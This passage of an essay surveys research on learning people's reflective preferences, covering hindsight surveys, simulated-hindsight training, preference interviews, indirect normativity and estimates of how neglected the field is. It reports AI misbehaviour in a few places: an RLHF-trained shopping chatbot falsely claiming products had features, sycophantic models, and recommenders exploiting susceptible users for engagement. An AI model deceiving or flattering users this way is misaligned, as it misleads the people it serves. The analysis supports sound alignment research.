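A court can make companies pay for harms that don't drive users away. Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 over Instagram's effects on young people, and the case made public Meta's figures on hidden like counts. The state also cited internal research in which young users described changing their notification settings as overwhelming. Such evidence makes it harder for a company to argue that people who keep the default settings have chosen them. If courts hold companies responsible for their defaults, a calmer default saves them legal costs that an A/B test doesn't measure.

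Chatbot developers face similar pressure. By November 2025, OpenAI was defending five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It had started searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive an alert if their child appeared to be at risk. These measures matter a great deal to the people they protect, but they address severe and recognizable harm, and courts are unlikely to award the nurse damages because she would rather have spent her evenings differently.

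The risk of lawsuits may also discourage companies from asking users whether they regret their use. A survey showing that many teenagers regret their time on an app could help its designers, but a plaintiff could later use it as evidence against the company. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer that it not run such surveys, unless the law also penalizes companies for failing to investigate.

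### Is research the bottleneck?

People disagree about why companies haven't closed the gap. In one online discussion, a commenter suggested that building better recommenders doesn't require much new research. For example, Facebook could offer a switch to turn off inflammatory political news, using classifiers that engineers already know how to build. If it doesn't, that may be because advertising rewards keeping people on the site, or because users have nowhere else to go. In that case, it might do more good to start new organizations that build better recommenders with existing knowledge.

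Someone replied that 99% of users would never use such a switch, so adding it wouldn't improve any number that Facebook's engineers care about. Users might also distrust it because they feared missing an important story or a post from a close friend. This person saw research as the bottleneck, and thought that if researchers gave companies a robust and well-tested measure of how well a system serves its users, most companies would start optimizing for it, even if that somewhat reduced growth or revenue in the short term.

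No such measure exists, which was the Netflix engineer's difficulty. The engineer was certain that people prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones but didn't know what else "aligned with user interests" would mean, or how to tell whether Netflix was making progress. The engineer also asked whether, if recommending what people say they want led more of them to cancel, that would mean they didn't really want to subscribe. One person replied with a low bar, that users should be better off because the recommender exists. Even this bar can be hard to meet, since that person had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which led them to watch more than they wanted. Another reply was to check whether people who get drawn in by autoplay are less likely to feel that Netflix improves their lives.

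The engineer's question is a problem for both sides. A new organization would need the same measure to show that its feed serves the nurse better than YouTube's does. It would also have trouble attracting Ben while his football team stays where it is. But Meta's comparison of survey questions counts against the hope that companies will adopt any good measure they receive. The company's researchers had 76,263 answers about whether videos were worth people's time, and they chose a different question because it predicted return visits better.

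A change that loses users would need support from outside the company. In the invented table, raising the weight from 2 to 3 makes three more people in a hundred glad of their viewing but lowers retention by 0.3 percentage points. A company might accept that loss if its competitors had to accept it too, or if customers could compare apps by how many users were glad of the time they spent. Both would require a measure that outsiders can check, and a company whose launch decisions depend on retention has little reason to develop one.

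## How can reflective preferences be learned?

University researchers have begun to develop methods that could supply such a measure. Some researchers ask people to judge a chatbot's answer again later, some show an evaluator what the answer would lead to, and some interview people about what they want. More ambitious proposals would have AI systems help people think through a decision, or predict what those people would conclude if they could think about it for a very long time.

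### Asking again later

The simplest way to get a hindsight judgement is to wait and then ask. But a developer doesn't know when to ask, because it can't see whether the man who wanted a bicycle repair shop ever opened one. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension, BITE, that looks for a suitable moment to ask.

When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, BITE uses a language model to check whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. BITE then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic, it calculates

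similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

If the result is above 0.5, BITE shows the user the old question and answer. It asks whether the conversation influenced a decision and whether the user would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share the browsing history since the conversation, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

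For example, someone who asked for cheap holiday destinations might see the second prompt when a booking confirmation arrives. The email doesn't prove that the chatbot's advice caused the booking, since the user may have picked the city to visit a friend. An advert for flights could also trigger the prompt, because it can use the same words. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore treat the email only as a cue to ask. Their rule probably also misses many real decisions. A confirmation with 50 different words can't score above 0.25 against a conversation with 200, even if the conversation contains every word in the email.

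Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, with an average of 44 hours between the two. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs, falling in 32. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about major decisions.

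The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another rated an answer higher after reading several research papers. Both had learned something relevant. But a third said the repeated surveys had drawn their attention to the chatbot's tendency to agree, so some of the lost trust may have come from the survey questions.

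BITE's main weakness is that it can't separate the effects of consequences, time and repeated questioning. A comparison group that received the second survey at random times would help separate them. Hindsight can also mislead people. If the man's shop fails because the council digs up the road outside, he may blame advice that was sensible when he got it.

### Training on simulated hindsight

For some decisions, waiting to see the consequences takes too long. If the shop takes a year to fail, the developer may have replaced the chatbot that recommended it by then. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator before asking for a judgement.

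In ordinary RLHF, someone who judges advice has to predict what will happen, and the advice can influence that prediction. Suppose a successful shop is worth 10 to the man, a failed one is worth -10, and his real chance of success is 30%. If an encouraging reply convinces him that the chance is 70%, the plan looks good to him:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-10) = 4

A simulator that never reads the reply and uses the real chance gives a different answer:

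0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (-10) = -4

The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly puts the chance at 40%, the plan is worth -2, and the chatbot can't raise that value by sounding more confident. But the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicted that most small shops would succeed, the chatbot would learn to encourage everyone who wants to open one.

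In the main experiments, a chatbot advised shoppers who were choosing between three products. It could see each product's price and eight features, while the shopper had to ask about them. Training had four steps:

1. A language model playing the shopper talked to the chatbot and then bought a product or left.
2. The simulator revealed the outcome, such as whether the television had the 8K resolution the shopper needed.
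3. The simulated shopper compared two such episodes and chose the better service.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

In the ordinary RLHF version, the simulated shopper rated the service before learning the outcome. As training went on, that chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose while its shoppers made worse purchases. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The RLHF chatbot claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

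Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers used these returns to measure regret. "True utility" was 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

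| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would see almost no difference between these chatbots, and might release the one that most of its customers would regret listening to. The results are also encouraging for developers, because hindsight training barely reduced immediate satisfaction.

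However, the researchers told every participant what to want. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, so the outcome shows whether the advice was good. A simulator might predict that the man would lose his savings, but not whether a year of being his own boss was worth it to him. RLHS can therefore correct false beliefs about an option's outcome, but someone still has to supply the standard for judging that outcome. RLHS also had little effect on flattery. On a sycophancy test (lower is better), the original model scored 0.685, the RLHF version 0.700 and the RLHS version 0.667.

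### Interviewing people about what they want

An interview can help supply that standard. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people in the US to describe a social media feed they would like. They randomly assigned each person either to an interview with an AI system or to writing a second description with some general advice.

The interviewer, which ran on GPT-5, asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the participant said how much that preference mattered. The interviewer turned the answers into a detailed specification, which the participant could correct. Another part of the system used the specification to remove irrelevant Bluesky posts and score the rest. Each participant compared a feed built from the original description with one built from either the interview or the second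 description.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People also liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their original feeds. These gains are moderate, and nearly three in ten people still preferred the feed they had described without help.

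Much like the interview, the written advice told people to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. But many changed their description so little that the two feeds shared posts or seemed nearly identical, which explains why "no preference" was the most common answer. Others didn't know what to write. General advice also can't point out what is missing from someone's description. One person had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was. The interviewer asked, learned that it was north-east Ohio, and produced a feed that the person preferred for its local focus. The difference between 33% and 28% was too small to show a reliable gain, though written advice may still have a small benefit that the study couldn't detect.

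The interview sometimes made feeds too narrow, and some participants found them repetitive. The system also scores posts one at a time, so it can't follow a request about the feed as a whole, such as the man's request for half an hour of football. The study shows that an interview can improve on a quick stated preference. Its main weakness is that people judged the feeds in the same session as the interview, so it doesn't show whether they would still want the new feed a month later.

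Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a conversation to build a reward model for one person. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker move around a grid of orchards, picking apples and collecting garbage, and judged whether it behaved respectfully towards the other workers. The system first showed them varied examples and asked them to explain each judgement. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others. For example, it might ask someone who objected to trespassing whether it would matter if the worker had only come to collect garbage. If this changed the person's idea of respect, they went through the examples again.

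Next, the system looked for the example it was least sure about, using

uncertainty = 1 - |P(respectful) - P(disrespectful)|

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so asking about it is more useful than asking about one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which has an uncertainty of 0.1. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and judged new examples on the person's behalf.

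The system that used reflective dialogue agreed with people's own judgements about respect 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A similar system that collected examples and explanations without the dialogue reached 59%. People had such different ideas of respect that a single small neural network trained on everyone's judgements did no better than chance. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. But small networks, each trained on 30 judgements from one person, reached 79%, so the dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and have given only a few examples.

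The gains are harder to interpret because participants judged the test examples after the dialogue, when several had already changed their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Someone who adopts a suggestion becomes easier for the system to predict, so part of the improvement may come from the system influencing people rather than modeling them more accurately.

### One question, two methods

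To apply simulated hindsight to the man's question about the bicycle repair shop, a developer would generate an encouraging reply and a cautious one, then simulate what he does after reading each. After the encouraging reply he signs a lease and the shop closes within eleven months, while after the cautious one he keeps his job and his money. An evaluator who sees both outcomes prefers the cautious reply, and after many similar comparisons the chatbot becomes more cautious when advising people about their savings. But the evaluator has assumed that keeping the money and the job is the better result, and nobody has asked the man why he wants a shop.

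Suppose an interviewer begins by asking a man why he wants to change his work. He says that he is tired of his office and happiest when he is fixing something. The interviewer asks whether the new work has to provide his whole income, and how much money he could lose without resenting it. He hasn't thought about either question. After a while, he decides that he would like to repair bicycles two days a week in a rented garage and risk no more than a fifth of his savings. The interviewer now knows much more about what the man wants, but neither of them knows whether the garage would attract enough customers, or whether he would hate doing the accounts.

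A better system would use both methods. It could interview him, simulate the plans that fit his answers, show him the likely results, and ask whether he still wanted the garage. It would then be helping him decide as well as measuring what he wanted.

### Helping people deliberate

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report by Critch and Krueger, describes AI-assisted deliberation, in which an AI system helps people reflect on information and reach decisions they "reflectively endorse". The system might find an argument that the person would have missed, or help with one that is too complicated to follow alone. Critch and Krueger expect this to help preference learning and other methods that depend on human feedback, because the feedback would be better considered.

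Critch and Krueger compare such a system to the advisers of a busy executive. Good advisers make difficult choices easier to evaluate, but they can also manipulate an executive who relies on them, whether or not they intend to. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest that researchers may need a definition of "misleading" that is precise enough to test. They also worry that people who deliberate with AI systems might come to trust one another less.

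Their early evidence that software can support this kind of thinking comes from trials of chatbots that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people examine and challenge their own thoughts. The chatbots reduced some symptoms of distress somewhat more than reading an e-book or waiting for a therapist did. But someone can feel better about a decision without having made a better one, so these trials are only indirect evidence.

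Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a goal for an AI that depends on far more deliberation than anyone could carry out. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its values, rather than a list of values. In Christiano's version, the AI's goal is roughly whatever a hypothetical person would settle on after thinking for an extremely long time with the help of powerful computers. He didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

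A developer could try to train a model to predict the result of such a deliberation, which nobody can actually run. People would first think about questions for an hour, and the model would learn to predict their conclusions. They would then think for another hour with the model's help, which should let them get further, and a new model would learn from the improved conclusions. After many rounds, the model's answers might resemble the result of a much longer deliberation. Critch and Krueger mention a related idea of Christiano's called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

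The main weakness of predicting a long deliberation is that nobody can check the answer. A developer can test whether a model trained on hour-long deliberations predicts what people conclude after a day, but no one can compare its prediction for a thousand years of thought with the real result. Small errors could also grow from round to round.

Critics have also asked why a long deliberation should end well. One argued that a person thinking alone would probably get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. Civilization seems to make progress over the very long run, but nobody understands the process well enough to reproduce it. Another critic pointed out that human deliberation has predictable faults, such as poor judgement of unfamiliar things, so a method less like human thinking might give better answers. It might, but its designers would need some other way to tell which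 answers were better.

There are practical objections too. An AI might become powerful before it could reason about such an abstract goal, and competing AI systems might have to act before any long deliberation was complete. Christiano suggests that an AI may not need the full answer at first. With only a basic understanding of human values, it could keep people in control, avoid falling behind its competitors, and learn the rest over time. People could then do much of the deliberating themselves, and fewer decisions would depend on a prediction that nobody can verify.

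### Finding a preference or creating one

The man hadn't thought of renting a garage before the interview. He may have worked out what he wanted, or he may have picked up the idea from the interviewer. We can ask how much of the answer is his own even if we doubt that he already had a settled preference.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes structured reflection as a way to help people explore and express their values. But the interviewers in these studies also influenced the answers. Popowski and colleagues report that participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and sometimes copied and pasted them. Interviewed participants also rated posts in their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs. The interview may have helped them recognize what they already wanted or made them more critical.

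Researchers could use four tests to tell these possibilities apart, although each can give the wrong answer.

| Test | Why a preference the interviewer created might pass | Why a preference the person already had might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: ask again weeks later | The person has got used to it | The person's circumstances have changed |
| Endorsement: show the person the reasoning behind the conclusion | A well-written summary is easy to agree with | The person can't put the real reasons into words |
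| Agreement across formats: ask for a choice, a rating and a price | The person remembers the first answer and wants to be consistent | The formats measure slightly different things |
| Resistance to steering: vary the interviewer's suggestions | Every version of the interviewer has the same bias | One version mentioned a fact the person needed |

A test of stability needs a comparison group, because people's views drift even when nobody interviews them. It also needs a longer wait than the 44 hours in the BITE study. Stability alone isn't enough, since Ben has watched gossip every night for a year and still doesn't value it.

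Showing people the reasoning is easy to arrange, and Popowski and colleagues already let participants correct the specification. But the specifications could run to a full page, and a tired participant might approve anything that sounded sensible. Researchers could plant an error, such as a line saying that the man wants to work alone when he has said the opposite. If he approved it, his approval of the other lines would mean little. (They would have to tell him afterwards and remove it.)

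Researchers could compare question formats by asking the man to choose between the garage and the shop, then asking a few days later how much of his savings he would put into each. If he chose the garage but would put more into the shop, they would have reason to doubt that the interview had reached a settled answer.

A test for steering is probably the most informative, because researchers can randomize the suggestions. Suppose they interview 400 people who want to leave their offices and repair things. The interviewer mentions renting a garage to half of them and taking a job in someone else's workshop to the rest. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second end up wanting a garage, the suggestion determined the answer for at least 30% of people. A study this size would easily detect such a difference and wouldn't need a platform's permission. Popowski and colleagues paid their 400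 participants $11 each, or $4,400 in total.

That difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since some people may not have known they could rent a garage. The researchers could then give each group the other group's suggestion, with the arguments for and against both, and ask again. If the groups converged, the interviewer had mostly informed people about an option. If they stayed apart, the order in which people heard the suggestions had influenced what they wanted.

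Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that researchers should focus less on dialogues where one side tries to persuade the other and more on joint inquiry, where both reason towards an answer. An interviewer with no position to defend has less reason to steer people, but the test is still necessary. The feed interviewer had no position to defend either, and its examples still ended up in people's answers.

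A skilled manipulator could pass the other three tests by giving someone a preference that was stable, consistent and easy to endorse. Varying the suggestions is more likely to expose this, unless the interviewers all share the same bias. If they all run on one language model that tends to recommend keeping savings in the bank, every version may push the man in the same direction, so researchers should include other models and human interviewers. Critch and Krueger ask for a definition of "misleading", and this test suggests a partial one. A suggestion misled someone if they withdraw the answer it led to once they learn what it left out.

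## Is the research neglected, and is more of it worth doing?

Many university departments could afford to run a test for steering, which would cost about $4,400. If nobody has run one, that is a weak reason to do it, because people also neglect questions whose answers would be of no use. In one online discussion, someone argued that a newcomer would do more good working on a formal understanding of people's goals under reflection than on machine learning, because many people work on machine learning and nobody works on the other problem, but this follows only if someone would use the results.

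### A rough calculation

We can keep neglect and value apart by multiplying three estimates:

value of added work = V × N × U

V is the good the work would do if people used it. N is the chance that nobody else would have done it in time. U is the chance that someone uses it, assuming nobody else would have done it. The table applies these to three projects, using invented numbers.

| Project | V | N | U | Value |
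|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measure of considered judgements that no company wants | 100 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| A small improvement to ordinary reward models | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A measure of considered judgements that a regulator plans to require | 100 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18 |

The unwanted measure is worth no more than the better reward model, because almost nobody would use it. This is true even though it would do five times as much good if people used it, and other researchers are far less likely to produce it. If it also costs twice as much to develop, it is the worse investment.

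When N is high, U is often low. A company that won't develop a measure because using it would lose users has the same reason not to adopt one from a university. Meta, for example, passed over the question about whether videos were worth people's time. So when industry neglects a topic because the results would cost it money, outsiders should raise their estimate of N and lower their estimate of U.

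Some research is neglected for reasons that wouldn't stop anyone from using its results. Following people for a year takes far longer than a typical product test, so a team that has to show results every six months may never try it. The same team might gladly use an inexpensive survey question that someone else had validated that way. People outside the large companies can use results too, since Bluesky lets anyone build a feed and users can install browser extensions without a platform's permission.

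If a company would develop the same measure three years later, an outsider's version adds only three years of use. That could still matter a great deal if people use chatbots to help make important decisions during those years.

### Counting papers

Critch defines neglect by comparing the progress in an area with the progress it needs, so counting papers can give at most half of the answer. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues provide one such count in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They started with four heavily cited papers and found 576 others, published between 2016 and 2024, that cited them. They kept the 94 in which values were a central concern, and two of the researchers read each one with a list of questions.

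| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Used some form of utility maximization | 87% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Treated values as unchanging | 53% |
| Based values on principles | 9% |
| Described values "thickly", in their social context | 3% |

In most of these papers, aligning a model with human values meant training it on choices, such as which of two replies is better, without explaining what those choices represent. Smart and colleagues also noticed a trend towards replacing human raters with language models. Some papers justified this on the grounds that people are expensive, slow or unreliable judges of their own preferences.

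The 82% figure doesn't measure neglect of reflective preferences, though. The annotators had to decide whether a paper treated values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles, and reflective preferences don't fit neatly into either category. The annotators would probably have classed an experiment on hindsight judgements under "preferences", along with ordinary RLHF.

The sample also leans towards preferences, because three of the four original papers are about RLHF and papers that cite them are more likely to discuss preferences. It ends in 2024, so it leaves out most of the work on interviews and hindsight.

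The annotators' disagreements are another problem. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 85.5% of the time when deciding between preferences and principles, but two people who each ticked "preferences" for a random 82% of the papers would agree about two thirds of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. It was 0.37 for this question and 0.07 for whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin, so the 3% in the table means very little. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%. They don't claim that their survey is objective.

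A count based on a keyword search has different weaknesses. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a search, run in November 2023, for computer science papers that combined a term such as "value alignment" or "human preference" with a term for AI. It returned 535 results, of which the researchers kept 90 after reading them. Counting all the results would have overstated the size of the literature about sixfold. The search would also miss a paper about "regret" or "considered judgement" unless the paper used one of the chosen phrases. It also excluded papers that hadn't reached their final published form.

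Funding figures are no more precise. Smart and colleagues cite the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme within the UK's AI Security Institute, as an example of government support, but that money is for alignment research in general, and the share that went to reflective preferences is unclear. Paying participants costs much less than researchers' time, and £15 million would cover the participants in more than 3,000 experiments the size of the steering test, which suggests that participant payments aren't holding the field back.

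The sizes of the existing experiments may be better evidence. BITE, the human test of simulated hindsight, the feed interviews and the two studies of reflective dialogue had 638 participants between them, while Facebook's test of its interest survey covered more than 10 million people. These aren't all the experiments, and a good study doesn't need 10 million people. Even BITE, which asked its users again later, was too short to show whether a decision like opening a bicycle repair shop was a good one.

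All these figures measure how much research is being done, and some researchers think little is needed. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first answering hard philosophical questions about human values. If they are right, reflective preferences could have almost no researchers and still not be neglected in Critch's sense, at least for now. But a chatbot that advises people about their savings should do more than avoid catastrophe, so someone who wants it to give good advice could accept Burns and colleagues' assumption and still consider the topic neglected.

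### Remembering a preference and questioning it

Researchers have been studying personalization, which can look like the same subject. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test of whether a chatbot remembers and follows what a user has told it. The test has 100 synthetic users with thirteen preferences each. GPT-4.1 helped write their life stories and past conversations.

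A user may state a preference outright, mention it in passing, hint at it through a metaphor or a rhetorical question, or reveal it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations. The test then adds unrelated conversations, so the chatbot has to find the preference in a history of up to 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Finally, the user asks for something like a restaurant recommendation, and another language model grades the reply.

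The seven models that Guo and colleagues tested did worse when the history was longer and when users expressed their preferences less directly. Many didn't bring up a preference unless prompted. A one-sentence reminder to check the user's past preferences helped the stronger models about as much as more elaborate methods did, except when the histories were extremely long.

In RealPref, the right answer is whatever the user prefers. If Ben had told his chatbot that he likes celebrity gossip before bed, a chatbot that remembered this and suggested gossip would get full marks. The test can't reward one that also remembered his complaints about being irritable and asked whether he still wanted the gossip. Guo and colleagues also required the preferences to be "Value-Free", which seems to exclude many of the wants people are most likely to reconsider.

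RealPref comes closest to testing reflective preferences when it asks a chatbot to generalize. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want environmentally friendly cleaning products, and a chatbot can infer this from her reason for buying the cosmetics. The models did worse at this than at following a preference the user had expressed. But here too, the researchers chose the correct answer in advance for an invented person. A test of reflective preferences would need real people, time for them to think, and a record of what they concluded. Such a test would be slower and more expensive to build, which may be why tests like RealPref are easier to find.

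### Is it a research area now?

Modelling preferences on reflection is now a research area, at least by the standard Critch used in 2020, so William_S's remark that it was not yet one is out of date. Separate groups have published experiments on hindsight, ideal preferences, interviews and reflective dialogue, mostly since 2023.

The area isn't very unified. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, lists several current alternatives to training on simple preferences. They include the thick models of value that Edelman and colleagues propose, and "strong" alignment, which requires a system not only to imitate people's judgements but also to understand their intentions and the effects of its own actions. A third, "bidirectional" alignment, includes helping people to understand AI systems and to step in when a system's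 goals are wrong. Several of these programmes would benefit from considered judgements, but they don't share a test or a name for what they are trying to learn.

Preference learning now includes a huge effort to make chatbots please their users and a much smaller one to find out what people would want after thinking about it. Progress on one could easily leave the other neglected.

### Will capable models work it out anyway?

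A sceptic can accept that the field is small and still advise against joining it. Language models keep getting better at predicting people, so perhaps one will eventually predict what Ben would conclude about gossip after a month's thought, even if nobody develops a special method for it.

There is some evidence that language models can predict people's survey answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, the model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as good as they were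 at reproducing their answers.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) later reported less encouraging results from 19 preregistered studies comparing people with simulations built from detailed information each person had provided. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations built only from demographics. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people give similar answers to many questions, so a model can score well by predicting the usual answer for everyone.

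Newer models may do better, but both studies tested whether a model could predict answers that people gave on the spot. Giving the same answer two weeks later doesn't mean that someone has thought about it. Researchers have to collect considered judgements before they can test whether a model can predict them.

Even a model that could predict what Ben would want on reflection might not act on that prediction. It could recommend gossip every night, despite predicting that he'd be happier without it, because its developer had trained it to bring him back. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's ability to identify susceptible users made it more dangerous to them. For the model to serve Ben's considered preferences, its developer would have to reward it for doing so.

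The developer could use the model's own predictions as the reward, by having it predict whether Ben would be glad a month later that he had watched each clip, and promoting the clips with a positive prediction. But someone would still need to check those predictions. Suppose one model predicts that 80% of users will be glad of their evening's viewing and another predicts 55%. Without records of what real users concluded, nobody can tell which is right, and a company that profits from longer viewing would be tempted to believe the higher figure.

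William_S made a related point in 2020. He expected people to want to do some of the work themselves so that they could check the solutions AI systems reached. Critch thinks that leaving questions about group decision-making methods to future AI systems would be "a terrible idea" because people would become less able to check the answers.

Better models therefore make it less valuable to collect huge datasets for training a system to predict people, since the system may learn most of what it needs from other sources. But a few hundred carefully collected judgements that no model has seen become more valuable, because more people will rely on predictions that need checking. On a procedural account of reflective preferences, the model also has to predict the result of a process that Ben would authorize, so somebody has to ask him about the process.

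### Could better models of people do harm?

In the earlier formula, V was always positive. But a company that could separate how much Ben values gossip from how strongly he feels drawn to it would know both what he'd be glad to avoid and which weakness to exploit. One reader of Critch's post asked whether companies might create additional risks if they could better understand people's preferences and distinguish them from their biases.

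To include this, we can split U into the chance that someone uses the work to help people and the chance that someone uses it against them:

value = N × (U_help × benefit - U_harm × harm)

Suppose the benefit is 10, the harm is 30, and the chance of helpful use is 0.3. If the chance of harmful use is 0.05, the part in brackets is 3 - 1.5 = 1.5, so the work is worth doing. If it is 0.15, the result is 3 - 4.5 = -1.5. The researcher should then leave the work alone even though nobody else is doing it, because the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit and it is better for the work to stay neglected.

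U_harm should include only misuse that the research makes possible. The added risk from better feeds is fairly small, because a company that wants to keep Ben watching already has years of records of what keeps him watching, and it doesn't need to know whether he regrets it. Interviews are more worrying because they record more sensitive information. If a man tells a chatbot why he hates his job, how much he has saved and what his wife thinks, that record would be far more useful to a scammer than his viewing history.

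The risk therefore depends a lot on what the researchers produce. A detailed model of one person could help someone manipulate that person. A test that detects whether an interviewer steered people's answers would mostly help catch manipulation, although a manipulator could also use it for practice. Guo and colleagues warn against using their synthetic profiles to spread disinformation or create fake identities, and they want users of personalized assistants to control their own data.

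Regulation could reduce the risk further. In a reply to a commenter, Critch defended the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, partly because it began a process in which governments decide how far systems may reason about people. He thought governments would eventually need to regulate the use of data as well as access to it, for example by banning its use to significantly deceive or manipulate people. To enforce such a ban, regulators would need a way to recognize manipulation.

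Critch's other concern was speed, because he expects progress in preference learning to bring powerful products to market sooner. This is more plausible for some research than others. A reward model that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use gives the developer a reason to release the chatbot earlier. Requiring that users still be satisfied with a chatbot's advice six months later would delay its release. Training with simulated hindsight is somewhere in between. It barely changed people's immediate satisfaction, so it gave the developer little that would attract new customers, but it could make a risky product easier to defend in court.

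Nisan, like Shah, thought that better techniques could also help restrain careless companies by showing that the public's demands are feasible. Koen Holtman, another commenter, doubted that regulators need to wait for research. He had worked at a company that made medical equipment, where regulators required detailed records of development and testing and could keep a product off the market. He thought regulators could treat AI developers the same way without any technical innovation.

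Holtman's point lowers the value of research meant mainly to show that oversight is possible, but it applies less here, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without learning whether the procedure measured anything important. OpenAI could have documented every step of the A/B test that favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o, and the records would have shown that users liked it.

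### What if the main problem is conflict between people?

Suppose the man finds a garage to rent, but a woman down the street wants the same garage for repairing furniture. Each has an AI assistant with a perfect model of what its user wants on reflection. The assistants could still bid against each other until the rent was too high for either business to make money.

This is roughly the concern that Critch and Christiano discussed under the 2020 post. Christiano suggested two ways society might manage once AI systems could reliably serve one person. Companies and governments could apply the same techniques to systems that serve an organization, and systems that represent individuals could take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but asked which of them technical research could solve. He thought it might do more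 good to improve the institutions directly, which he didn't consider a job for computer scientists in particular, or to make AI systems better at the tasks that help a society guide itself.

Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He didn't think making systems even more faithful to their users would solve this. He argued that developers should build systems that fit into society from the beginning, so that outsiders can see what a system is doing and can tell that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he said, people will fight over what the system is doing. He thought such systems were necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

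The garage example gives some support to both Critch and Nisan. Two perfectly loyal assistants can make things worse, as Critch feared. But the man only wants to work two days a week, and the woman may need only three. Assistants could suggest sharing the garage if they knew this, but not if they knew only that both people wanted it. Nisan similarly argued that some solutions involving several people may require the ability to serve one person well. Once developers can build a system that does what one person wants, they could build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. Nisan suspected that carelessly aligned systems wouldn't be good enough for this.

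Some conflicts would remain after any amount of reflection, because people can think carefully and still want incompatible things. Groups also have standards that aren't just the sum of their members' preferences. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. A system trained on everyone's pooled preferences could miss both the differences and the shared principles.

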